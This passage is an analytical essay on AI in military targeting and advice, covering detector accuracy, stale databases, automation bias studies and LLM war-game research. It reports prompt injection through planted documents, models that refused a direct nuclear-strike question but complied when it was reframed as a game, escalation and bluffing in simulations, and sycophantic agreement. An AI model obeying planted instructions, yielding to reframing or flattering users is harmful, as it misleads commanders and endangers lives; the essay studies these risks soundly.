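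Buyers can't avoid the problem by choosing the detector that does best in a trial. *SULAND v2* (2026) compared detectors of small landmines and found that their ranking changed when the location, ground or light differed from the training images. Larger models were not reliably better. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) found that detectors trained with artificial aerial images imitating a new region did 4 to 23 per cent better than ones trained only on the old region. But developers need to know the new region in advance to use this method, and armies do not always know where they will fight next.

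### What the accuracy figures show

According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Air Force Times noted in March 2026 that the software's accuracy had fallen below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* adds that the analysts worked with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and that the software's training data included a large share of desert scenes.

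If these percentages are shares of the objects present, the software missed 40 in every 100 and the analysts missed 16. Neither account gives the number of false alarms, how long the software and the analysts took, or the analysts' score in bad weather. Without that last score, the two can't be compared in the worst conditions, where a comparison would be most useful because people also see badly in fog.

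The Pentagon does not seem to have released a newer accuracy figure for Maven. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over Maven's image analysis in 2023, and its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says the software tells objects from non-objects "with high accuracy". MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency has also drawn up formal evaluation criteria and accredited two models, one of them in its Maven programme. Outsiders may find such work harder to check in future. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that two members of Congress had asked the defence secretary to justify steep cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office and explain why he had classified its weapons reports.

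Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reports from Manson's book that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. Long after the software was first applied to Ukraine, it was still producing ten wrong detections per square kilometre, or 4,000 for an area 20 kilometres on each side. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many correct detections came with them and how quickly an analyst can dismiss a wrong one.

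A detector's confidence score is also a poor guide to whether the detector is right. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting system was about 25 per cent accurate in real conditions while reporting 90 per cent confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the case, blamed the failure on training with the wrong data. An officer who took the 90 per cent literally would have overestimated the odds of a correct identification by a factor of 27, putting them at 9 to 1 in favour when they were 3 to 1 against.

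Pierson (2026), who used to direct analysis at the NGA, nonetheless considers computer vision a mature technology in *Sensing the Threat*. She blames its slow adoption on institutions, and says that analysts treat the software as advisory even where it outperforms people working alone. Much of this disagreement is about which task the software has to do. Software can detect that vehicles have appeared at an empty base without identifying their type, but targeting may depend on telling a T-72 tank from a T-90. Pierson herself warns that models trained on fixed data for this finer work can quickly become obsolete as adversaries modify their equipment. Secrecy rules often keep developers from the images they need for retraining, and approval procedures prevent models from being updated.

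Detectors also find things that people miss. During one live raid in Somalia, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom no human screener had seen. On another occasion, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the Maven team later ran the same video through the software, it detected him in less than a second.

One member of the team argued that the ten civilians killed in Kabul in August 2021 would have lived if Maven's detectors had reached the drones' video feeds sooner. A detector might have marked the child in the courtyard. It would also have correctly labelled the white Corolla a car, but that would not have corrected the strike cell's mistake about the driver.

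### Correct queries and outdated records

Data fusion software combines reports on one map by matching their coordinates, times or identifying numbers. A bad match can make one tank appear as two, or link a radio signal to the wrong house.

Even an exact match can mislead if the database entry is out of date. Suppose an analyst asks what stands at a certain position, and the software correctly displays the entry for it, "naval headquarters, confirmed". The entry was true when it was written, but the headquarters moved out years ago and nobody updated it. A confidence level beside the entry may rate the original source or the match, and neither rating falls as the entry ages unless the designers have allowed for age. Early reports blamed outdated data of this kind for the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

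If 2 per cent of the buildings in a database change their use each year and nobody rechecks them, about 18 per cent of the entries will be wrong after ten years. A second database copied from the first will contain the same errors.

Armed forces made this mistake before they had AI. In May 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Intelligence officers had misplaced a Yugoslav arms agency on the map, and the databases that should have revealed the error still had the embassy at its old address. Manson describes a targeting device in Afghanistan in 2001 that ran out of power and, when it came back on, had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own. The missile struck the Americans using the device. If the disputed track number on the Vincennes did mislead the crew, the error was similar, because the computer would have given a correct reading for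 the wrong aircraft.

An analyst who opened an old paper file would probably see the date on it. A fused map can show a sighting from this morning and an entry from ten years ago with identical symbols, and software that ranks targets can carry the old entry forward without showing it. Designers can fix this by displaying the date and lowering the confidence as an entry ages. Fusion software can also tag every piece of data with its origin, which can make the fault easier to trace afterwards. Pierson recommends change detection, in which software compares new images with older ones. It could alert analysts to a building that has changed since they last recorded its use.

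A model can also fail because the patterns it learned have gone out of date. Probasco and colleagues cite models that predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains successfully until 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits and the models began to fail. A model of how an enemy moves supplies could fail in the same way once the enemy changes its routine, even if the database records every truck's location correctly.

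### Language models

A language model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next piece, selects one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities come from training on a huge amount of human writing, usually followed by training on people's ratings of the model's answers. Stadelmann stresses that this training teaches a model what is plausible, and that a plausible statement can be false.

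Suppose a watch officer asks a model which squadron flies from a certain airfield. Even if the model has no document that answers the question, a squadron number may still be the most likely continuation of its sentence, so it supplies one. It states the invented number as fluently as a real one. Developers reduce this problem by having the model search a library of documents and cite what it finds. The officer can then open the cited document if she has time, but the model can still summarize it incorrectly.

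Stadelmann uses a riddle to show how a model can follow a familiar pattern instead of the text it is given. In the riddle, a surgeon who is a boy's father says he can't operate on the boy because the boy is his son. Asked how the surgeon was related to the boy, a "reasoning" model answered that the surgeon was his mother. That is the right answer to the well-known version of the riddle, which confuses readers who assume that surgeons are men. The model had presumably encountered that version many times and repeated its answer, although the question stated that the surgeon was the father. Developers can correct a model's answer to any single riddle, but an intelligence report that closely resembles a familiar story could mislead a model in the same way.

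Models also pick up political leanings from their training. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites an evaluation based on United Nations Security Council records in which models generally favoured Western countries and disfavoured Russia. Western officers often share this leaning, so they are unlikely to notice it in a model's answer.

The wording of a question can change a model's answer, even when the facts stay the same. The benchmark also cites a study in which models made different decisions when a crisis prompt was reworded or run again. Repeated runs can differ because the software usually chooses among likely words partly at random. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that, during preparation for an experiment, several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision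 was presented as a move in an academic game about an invented resource called "oranium".

Rewording a question can change a person's answer as well as a model's. But a staff officer who hears the same question twice in five minutes will usually notice and give the same answer, while a model in a fresh session has no record of the earlier question. A commander could use this by asking the question several times in different words, in separate sessions, and treating disagreement as a warning. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because all the answers come from the same training.

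Models also tend to agree with the person who asks, as Manson notes. One likely reason is that the people who rate answers during training often prefer those that support their own view. For an officer who already expects an attack, this could be worse than no advice. Suppose her question shows that she thinks a contact is hostile. If the model agrees for 90 per cent of hostile contacts but also for 60 per cent of harmless ones, its agreement is only 1.5 times as likely when the contact is hostile. If she first put the chance of a hostile contact at 10 per cent, she should raise it to about 14 per cent. If she believes that the model is right 90 per cent of the time for both kinds of contact, she will raise it to 50 per cent.

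Confidence is well calibrated when it matches how often statements prove true, so that those made with 90 per cent confidence are right nine times in ten. When a language model writes "almost certainly", the phrase is part of the text it generates and may not reflect how often such statements are right. Engineers have methods for producing better-calibrated scores, but Stadelmann says that existing commercial systems often lack them.

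A system that does one narrow job is easier to test for all these faults. Probasco and colleagues worry about the all-purpose "battle buddy", a chatbot that identifies units, analyses intelligence, proposes plans and sends commands to vehicles. Good results on summaries would be little evidence that its plans are sound, and its chat format encourages operators to ask for things that nobody has tested.

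### Language models in war games

Researchers have used simulated crises to study how language models might advise commanders. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national-security experts, playing in teams, a fictional confrontation between the United States and China, then had language models answer in place of the teams. The models agreed with the experts in many ways, but their responses could be more aggressive and shifted when the scenario changed. Their responses did not differ significantly when the instructions described the players as pacifists rather than aggressive sociopaths, so the models were poor stand-ins for a varied group of people. The models in that study are now old.

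In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer contest between three newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three now have successors. Each model played the leader of a nuclear-armed state. On every turn, both sides wrote an assessment and a forecast of the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intended action and chose an actual one, which could differ. The 30 possible actions, described to the models in words without numbers, ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was changed knew it was an accident. The tournament had 21 games and 329 turns in total.

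| Share of games in which the model reached each level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

These percentages rest on few games. Each model played 14 times, counting games against itself twice, so Gemini's 7 per cent is a single case. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from the accident rule, which worsened moves that were already extreme. Eight of the available actions were concessions of some kind, and no model chose any of them on any turn. Nuclear threats and attacks made the opponent back down only 25 per cent of the time.

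The effect of deadlines is the most relevant result for a commander under pressure. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. Its win rate against the other models rose from zero to 75 per cent. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change. Even so, GPT-5.2 could have passed as a restrained adviser in a safety test without a time limit.

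The models' written doubts did little to restrain them. In one game Claude wrote in its assessment, "I may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", and threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn. In another, Claude was winning with two turns left, including the current one, and its assessment treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve, but GPT-5.2 then escalated and won.

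Games like these can show that a behaviour occurs, and that it changes when the experimenter alters a deadline or a sentence. They can't show how often AI advice would be wrong, because in a fictional crisis there is no fact about whether the other side was going to attack, so nobody can count false alarms and misses. Payne's models were also making decisions as heads of state, with no human to overrule them, in a game with a winner. A model may treat a move in a game differently from a request for advice about real people, as did the models that refused the direct question about a nuclear strike. No people played Payne's game, so it can't show whether experienced officers would have done better.

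Aggressive advice may also come from a model that interprets the evidence correctly but has a lower threshold for using force than the commander would choose. If the tendency is consistent, she can allow for it, as she would with a hawkish member of her staff. The tendency is much harder to allow for if it appears only under a deadline or depends on how the question is phrased.

### Feeding the system false evidence

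Commanders have long tried to deceive each other. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used dummy equipment, false radio traffic and double agents to persuade the Germans that the main invasion would come near Calais. The plan worked partly because many German commanders already thought Calais was the obvious place to land. To deceive a staff like theirs, an enemy needs a story that is consistent across several sources, and the story works best if the staff already half believe it.

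Decoys can fool a detector as well, and so can a carefully designed pattern on a vehicle, which can lower the detector's score for the vehicle even though a person can still see it in the picture. *ARMOR* (2026) describes a way to train aerial detectors to resist such patterns. In one test, the hardened detector's confidence was 0.90 with no attack and 0.73 and 0.71 under two kinds of attack, all above the usual threshold of 0.5. Simulated bad weather lowered the confidence of every model tested in the same work. Defences therefore help, but an enemy who learns of one can look for a way round it.

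False text can mislead language models. Maven's inputs include social media posts, which an enemy can fabricate. The enemy can also plant documents containing instructions to the model, which the model may follow as if they came from its user. A human analyst who found an order to ignore previous reports in the middle of a captured letter would think it odd and tell someone.

Models can also fall for ordinary bluffing. In Payne's games, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time when the stakes were low. Once it used nuclear weapons or made graver threats, it usually went further than it had announced. The opposing models could see its earlier moves but did not adapt. People can also be deceived by someone who has built a reputation for honesty.

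Combining data from several sources can make deception harder. A dummy tank that looks right in a photograph may be too cold in infrared and may send no radio signals, and software can compare the three faster than a staff can. This protection disappears if the seemingly separate sources all depend on the same planted report. Staff members can also become suspicious for reasons nobody programmed, such as a double agent's information being too good, and can then ask him new questions.

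### Which errors people share

Stadelmann argues that people and machines make very different errors because they reach their answers so differently. That is true of image classifiers that labelled clouds as school buses, but less true of language models, which learned from people. Language models tend to stick to a familiar story and agree with a superior, as staff in any headquarters do.

Unfamiliar errors are often safer because an officer checking the advice can spot them more easily. If a detector labels a cloud as a bus, anyone who looks at the picture can see the mistake. She will miss such an error only if the screen shows a label without the picture, or if the detector has failed to mark something and she has no reason to look. But when a model shares her own prejudgement, she can read everything it has written and find nothing wrong. Such correlated errors make a second opinion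 less useful than it seems.

Human and machine errors are also corrected differently. A person who listens when a colleague says "that's the airliner from Bandar Abbas" can change their mind at once. A detector can't be corrected this way, but its developers can retrain it, as they did for Ukraine, and give the improved version to every user. The table compares the main errors. It describes what usually happens, and good design or training can change several of the entries.

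| Error | Cause | Trigger | Visibility | Consistency | Ease of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | | | | | |
| Scenario fulfilment | Strong expectation of an attack | A warning, then an ambiguous contact | Low for colleagues who heard the same warning | Varies between people and days | Hard in the moment; an outsider can help |
| Overlooking something | Tiredness or too much to watch | Long shifts, many screens | Low until harm occurs | Irregular | Rest, more staff, or a detector |
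| Repeating a false report | Trust in a colleague | Shortage of time | Low, because it looks like confirmation | Spreads within a team | Easy if someone checks the original reading |
| **Machines, with a close human counterpart** | | | | | |
| Relying on an outdated record | Nobody updated the entry | Any query about that entry | Low if the date is hidden | Same answer every time | Easy once someone notices |
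| Prejudgement learned from human text | Common patterns in the training data | A case that resembles a familiar one | Very low for users who share it | Fairly steady | Hard; needs retraining or a contrary source |
| Agreement with the user's premise | Training that rewards pleasing answers | A leading question | Low for the person who asked | Depends on the question | Ask neutrally, or argue the opposite case |
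| Misplaced confidence | Scores or wording that do not track accuracy | Unfamiliar cases | Low without a record of past results | Often steady within one setting | Moderate; needs test data from that setting |
| **Machines, with a partial human counterpart** | | | | | |
| Failure in new weather or terrain | Training images from elsewhere | A new theatre or season | High for false boxes, low for misses | Steady while conditions last | Moderate; needs new labelled images |
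| Fabricated statement | Selection of plausible words | A question the data can't answer | Low in fluent prose | Varies between runs | Easy if the user can open the source |
| **Machines, with no close human counterpart** | | | | | |
| Failure on a trivial change of image | Reliance on details people ignore | A printed patch or small alteration | High if a person sees the image | Often repeatable | Hard; attackers can adapt |
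| A different answer to the same question | Random selection of words | Running the prompt again | High if the user repeats it, otherwise none | Inconsistent by nature | Easy to detect, harder to remove |

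## What officers do with a machine's advice

Some machine errors are easy to spot and others are very hard, so the result depends heavily on how officers treat the advice. They can follow it or reject it, and it can be right or wrong, which makes four possible outcomes.

| | The officer follows it | The officer rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| The advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

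Automation bias can also occur when the software gives no advice, a case that does not fit in the table. If the software fails to detect an attacker, an officer who relies on it may do nothing because she has heard no alarm. Psychologists call this an error of omission, as opposed to an error of commission, which is following a wrong recommendation.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) uses a narrower definition, under which a person shows the bias only if evidence against the machine's advice was available. The bias is weak if the person never looked at that evidence, and strong if they looked and followed the machine anyway. A clearer display might prevent the weak form, but it would do little for an officer who has seen the contrary evidence and still trusts the computer more.

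An officer can also follow wrong advice for good reasons. Suppose a machine judges 90 per cent of contacts correctly, an officer working alone judges 80 per cent correctly, and their mistakes are independent. On average, they will disagree on 26 contacts in every 100, and the machine will be right on 18 of those and the officer on eight. If she can't tell which are which, she does best to follow the machine every time, even though she will give up a right answer eight times in 100. An officer who always kept to her own judgment would avoid those eight errors but make 18 others. A study that counts only one kind of error can therefore make a sensible policy look like a bad one.

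Correct use can be a matter of luck, too. An officer who approves every recommendation without reading it will be right whenever the software is right. The difference between this and a careful check shows only when a recommendation is wrong.

### Patriot, Überlingen and Petrov

American Patriot batteries received both good and bad advice from their computers during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, according to a later review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

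The first was a British Tornado, returning to Kuwait on the night of 22 March. A Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic request for identification. The crew thought a missile was coming for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Britain's Ministry of Defence later found that the computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and that Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

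On 2 April another battery's system misidentified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, the officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready" but did not order them to fire, and the system launched anyway because it was in automatic mode. If so, the officer had not accepted a recommendation.

Jovchevski and colleagues treat the shootdowns as automation bias because the operators followed the computer's classification even after noticing that some of its displays were wrong. But they exclude from automation bias errors by people who had no reasonable chance to check, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had little chance, with a minute to act and poor communications. Whoever set the criteria and taught the crews to trust them was at least as much at fault as the crews.

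A civilian accident is a clearer case of algorithm aversion than the Vincennes, which writers usually cite, because Aegis had made no recommendation for the crew to reject. On 1 July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were on a collision course above Überlingen, in southern Germany. The air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later their automatic collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb, while the cargo jet's system issued one to descend. The Russian pilots rejected their system's correct advice because the controller, whom they had reason to trust, had told them the opposite. The planes collided, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died.

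The best-known officer to correctly reject a machine's warning is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was on duty in the bunker that received data from the Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that five missiles seemed far too few for an American first strike, that the satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it, and that the ground radars showed nothing. Investigators eventually blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

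Petrov looked for evidence from sources other than the satellites, and he knew enough about the system to doubt it, but he later said he had thought the odds were about even. He also believed a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles. That was an expectation about the enemy, like the Israeli analysts' mistaken belief in 1973 that Egypt would not attack, although Petrov's was right. One success can't show that officers in general know when to overrule a computer.

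### Why trust goes wrong

People have little reason to keep watching a machine that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of automation research that found people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. In a 1993 laboratory experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, people monitoring a system caught about a third of its failures when its reliability was constant and about four-fifths when it varied.

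The time that checking takes makes this worse. If software is right 98 per cent of the time and each check takes ten minutes, an officer will find an average of one error in every 50 checks, or about one every eight hours. If the developers raise the accuracy to 99.5 per cent, she will find about one every 33 hours. On most days she will then find no errors, and she will learn to see checking as a waste of time.

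Jovchevski and colleagues describe two explanations of automation bias: people want to save effort, and they trust the machine too much. The evidence supports both. Belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted whether people followed wrong advice when they could easily see the contrary information, but attention and effort mattered more when that information was harder to get.

A confidence score offers another shortcut. A label such as "hostile, 92 per cent" looks like a summary of the evidence, so an officer may act on it without checking the radar track. If she does check, and the track seems threatening, she may become more confident in the label. But the software probably used the same track to calculate the score, in which case she has counted the same evidence twice.

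Blame can also affect whether officers follow a machine's advice. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, describe "moral buffering", in which people avoid guilt by sharing responsibility for a decision with a machine. An officer who overrules the software and turns out to be wrong bears that responsibility alone.

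People often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still does better than they do. Officers have many chances to see mistakes, because most warnings can be false when real attackers are rare. An officer who has dismissed 20 false alarms in a week has good reason to doubt the next alarm, even though it may be real.

### Pilots, radiologists and the public

Aviation researchers measured these effects first. In a simulator experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in 1992, pilots had an engine fire, and a checklist told them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Seventy-five per cent of the pilots with an automated checklist did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted it. So did 25 per cent of those with a traditional checklist. Some pilots therefore followed bad advice even without automation, but the automated checklist added 50 percentage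 points to the error rate.

In a later experiment in the series, some pilots who had shut down an engine after a false fire warning remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had never shown them. This was another similarity to the Vincennes incident.

Errors of omission can be just as common. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor simulated flight instruments, some with an automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to report an event that the instruments showed, the students who had it responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with about 97 per cent for those without it.

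Expertise reduces the problem but does not remove it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20 per cent right and the most experienced about 46 per cent. Jovchevski and colleagues, however, cite a study in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

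In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn studied the military decision of whether an aircraft is friendly or enemy. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell the aircraft apart by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each.

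After each answer, most participants received a second opinion and could change their minds. The experimenters randomly varied whether the opinion came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was right, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. One-ninth of the rounds included no advice.

Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers. When the advice came from an algorithm, those with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed about 20 per cent, those with moderate knowledge changed 25 per cent, and those with the most changed 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a case of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. People who got every practice aircraft wrong later changed more than a quarter of their answers on an algorithm's advice, while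 those who got every one right changed 18 per cent.

The curve shows how readily people changed their answers, which is a poor measure of automation bias because some of the changes corrected a mistake. Its upper end also includes few people, since three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on an index of AI background that runs from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. A smaller analysis is more informative because it separates helpful changes from harmful ones. Among people who did badly in practice, those with little AI background made about as many harmful changes as helpful ones, while among those with the most background, nearly 70 per cent of such changes were helpful.

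### The West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains many US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The main results cover only the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful participant could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer.

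| | Cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Wrong advice followed | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The two percentages for wrong advice differ because the lower one is calculated over all the trials. The AI's advice was right in about half of them, so including those trials roughly halves the rate. The better estimate of how often a cadet will follow wrong advice is 8.3 per cent, or about one time in 12. It comes from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice score, knowledge of AI and trust in AI. The estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.4 to 12.1 per cent, because the cadets made only 20 such errors.

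Even this denominator is too broad. It includes trials in which the participant's first answer was already wrong and matched the machine's advice, so there was no right answer to give up. If first answers were about as accurate as in practice (77 per cent for the cadets and 52 per cent for the others), the cadets abandoned a right answer for wrong advice about 10 per cent of the time, and the comparison group about 35 per cent. These rough estimates suggest that the real gap may be wider than the published one.

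The rejection figures are much less reliable. Kahn and colleagues count people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it, but a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and then received matching AI advice had nothing to change. The study seems to have counted such trials as rejections. Each of the 236 cadets completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 trials should have had AI advice of any kind. The reported total is 516, which suggests that it includes the trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer.

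About 258 of those trials would have had correct advice. If all 229 "rejections" were real, the cadets rejected correct advice nine times in ten, which is hard to believe of people who got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right. In most of the 229, the cadet and the AI were probably both right from the start. The 44 per cent therefore can't be used as a rate of algorithm aversion, or to support the paper's conclusion that both groups were more inclined to reject good advice than to accept bad advice.

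The finding that cadets follow wrong advice less often is better supported, but the reason for it is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain it, though they acknowledge that they can't prove this. The two surveys took place in 2022 and 2025, and ChatGPT became available between them. All the cadets were at an American academy, whereas the comparison group came from nine countries. The cadets were also far better at the task, and people who can identify an aircraft need advice less. A gap remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

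The cadets were students who took a survey for a few bonus points, with no commander waiting for an answer and no ship to protect. The experiment also did not measure errors of omission, because participants always judged the aircraft first and never had to notice one that the AI had missed.

Cadets changed their answers at almost the same rate for an algorithm as for a human analyst (6.5 and 6.1 per cent on the measure the paper uses for this comparison), so whatever made them give way was hardly specific to AI. They gave way nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing, at 8.5 per cent against 4.6 per cent. In the experiment, tested and untested advisers were both right half the time, so this was not the well-calibrated trust that Kahn and colleagues take it to be. The cadets could not have known that the tested advisers were no more accurate, and a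 buyer who believes a vendor's claims about testing is in the same position.

### Decisions about whether to kill

The cadets only had to name an aircraft, but participants in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) had to decide whether to fire a missile, after being reminded that a mistake could kill children. They saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and they then chose whether to fire.

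The robot's advice was random and contradicted participants half the time. When it did, they reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in a laboratory experiment with 135 people and in 67.3 per cent of cases in an online experiment with 423. Their accuracy when the robot disagreed fell from about 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online. A robot with a human face and gestures had only slightly more influence than a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box. People followed the robots even though the robots had introduced themselves as fallible.

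That is a large effect, but some of the changes were reasonable given what participants knew and believed. They were only about 55 per cent confident in their first answers, never learned whether they had been right, and rated the online robots as better at the task than themselves. Those who kept their answers had started out more confident (about 66 per cent) than those who changed them (about 49 per cent). The experiments also had no human adviser, so they can't show that people trusted the robot more than they would have trusted a colleague.

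Participants were more willing to change an identification from "enemy" to "civilian" than from "civilian" to "enemy". If officers behave the same way, wrong advice would be more likely to stop a justified attack than to cause an unjustified one. But officers in a war may be less reluctant to kill than participants in a simulation, especially when their own crew is in danger.

Dobos and colleagues found almost the opposite of Holbrook's result. They showed 81 Australian officer cadets short films of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers and asked them to decide, in the role of a remote gunner, whether to shoot. Some films had boxes and labels like those of a real object detector. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to how often the cadets decided correctly.

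In one set of films, the cadets were much more likely to decide correctly when the stranger held a rifle than when he held a camera, so false alarms were the more common error. Correct labels did not noticeably reduce false alarms, but with so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Dobos and colleagues had also told the cadets that the labels might be inaccurate, so the cadets may have ignored them.

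Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, summarises a larger experiment, published with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross as *Black Box Warfare* (2026). The researchers built a replica of a targeting system in use and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians were likely to die. The gap disappeared when the researchers supplied more detail. They found no evidence of automation bias.

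This is good evidence that soldiers will not approve everything a computer proposes. But preferring human sources is different from rejecting correct advice. If many of the proposed strikes were mistaken, approving fewer would be an improvement. A reader commenting on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the study, wondered whether soldiers who knew that researchers were watching had behaved as they would in a war.

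Senior officers also report cautious attitudes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. The survey randomly varied the features of hypothetical systems to estimate how each feature affected trust. Officers trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, was precise, left people some control and was subject to international oversight. Lushenko argues that these results contradict claims that service members defer uncritically to machines.

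Officers who say they distrust a machine's advice may still decide as it recommends, just as pilots who shut down the wrong engine might have said beforehand that they would check the instruments. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Some participants who expressed such doubts still reached the decision the robot had recommended, and gave their own reasons for it. Those reasons alone can't show whether the robot had influenced them.

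### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how well participants could judge for themselves. Holbrook's participants had to remember a symbol they had seen for less than a second, while the Australian cadets could watch a man raise a rifle. People rely on advice when their own evidence is poor, which is sensible if the adviser is good but dangerous otherwise.

Jovchevski and colleagues report that automation bias tends to increase when a system recommends a specific action instead of only helping with the analysis. The faulty checklist specified which engine pilots should shut down, while the Australian labels only named objects.

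The studies also measured different things. Horowitz and Kahn counted changed answers, *Black Box Warfare* counted approvals, and Lushenko asked about trust. The same officers could distrust AI in a survey, approve fewer strikes when AI recommended them than when a human analyst did, and still change their reading of a blurred image when AI disagreed with it.

An analyst who checks a box around a tank against a photograph is in much the same position as the Australian cadets. A watch officer with an ambiguous radar track and three minutes to act is closer to Holbrook's participants, except that she has training and a crew to consult. Commanders who approve a list of targets may have the least information to judge by, since they see summaries of evidence that other people and programs have already interpreted.

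The most useful way to judge whether AI adds risk is to compare a machine's wrong advice with the same wrong advice from another source. In the engine-fire experiment, automation made matters much worse. The West Point study found hardly any difference between an algorithm and a human analyst, and the Israeli study found that people were more cautious with the machine. On this evidence, officers are vulnerable to any confident adviser whose advice they can't easily check, but they have no general tendency to obey computers more than colleagues.

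### What changes reliance

A popular proposal is to make officers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested the idea in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, and the extra step did not make the task take longer. But they agreed less often whether the AI was right or wrong, so the step reduced automation bias and also increased aversion to the AI's advice.

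Having an officer decide before she sees the machine's advice may fail when her first judgement is weak. Holbrook's participants had all given their own answers before they heard the robot's, and most still changed them when the robot disagreed. But an officer's first answer also records what she thought without the machine, so her headquarters can later count how often the advice improved her decision and how often it made it worse.

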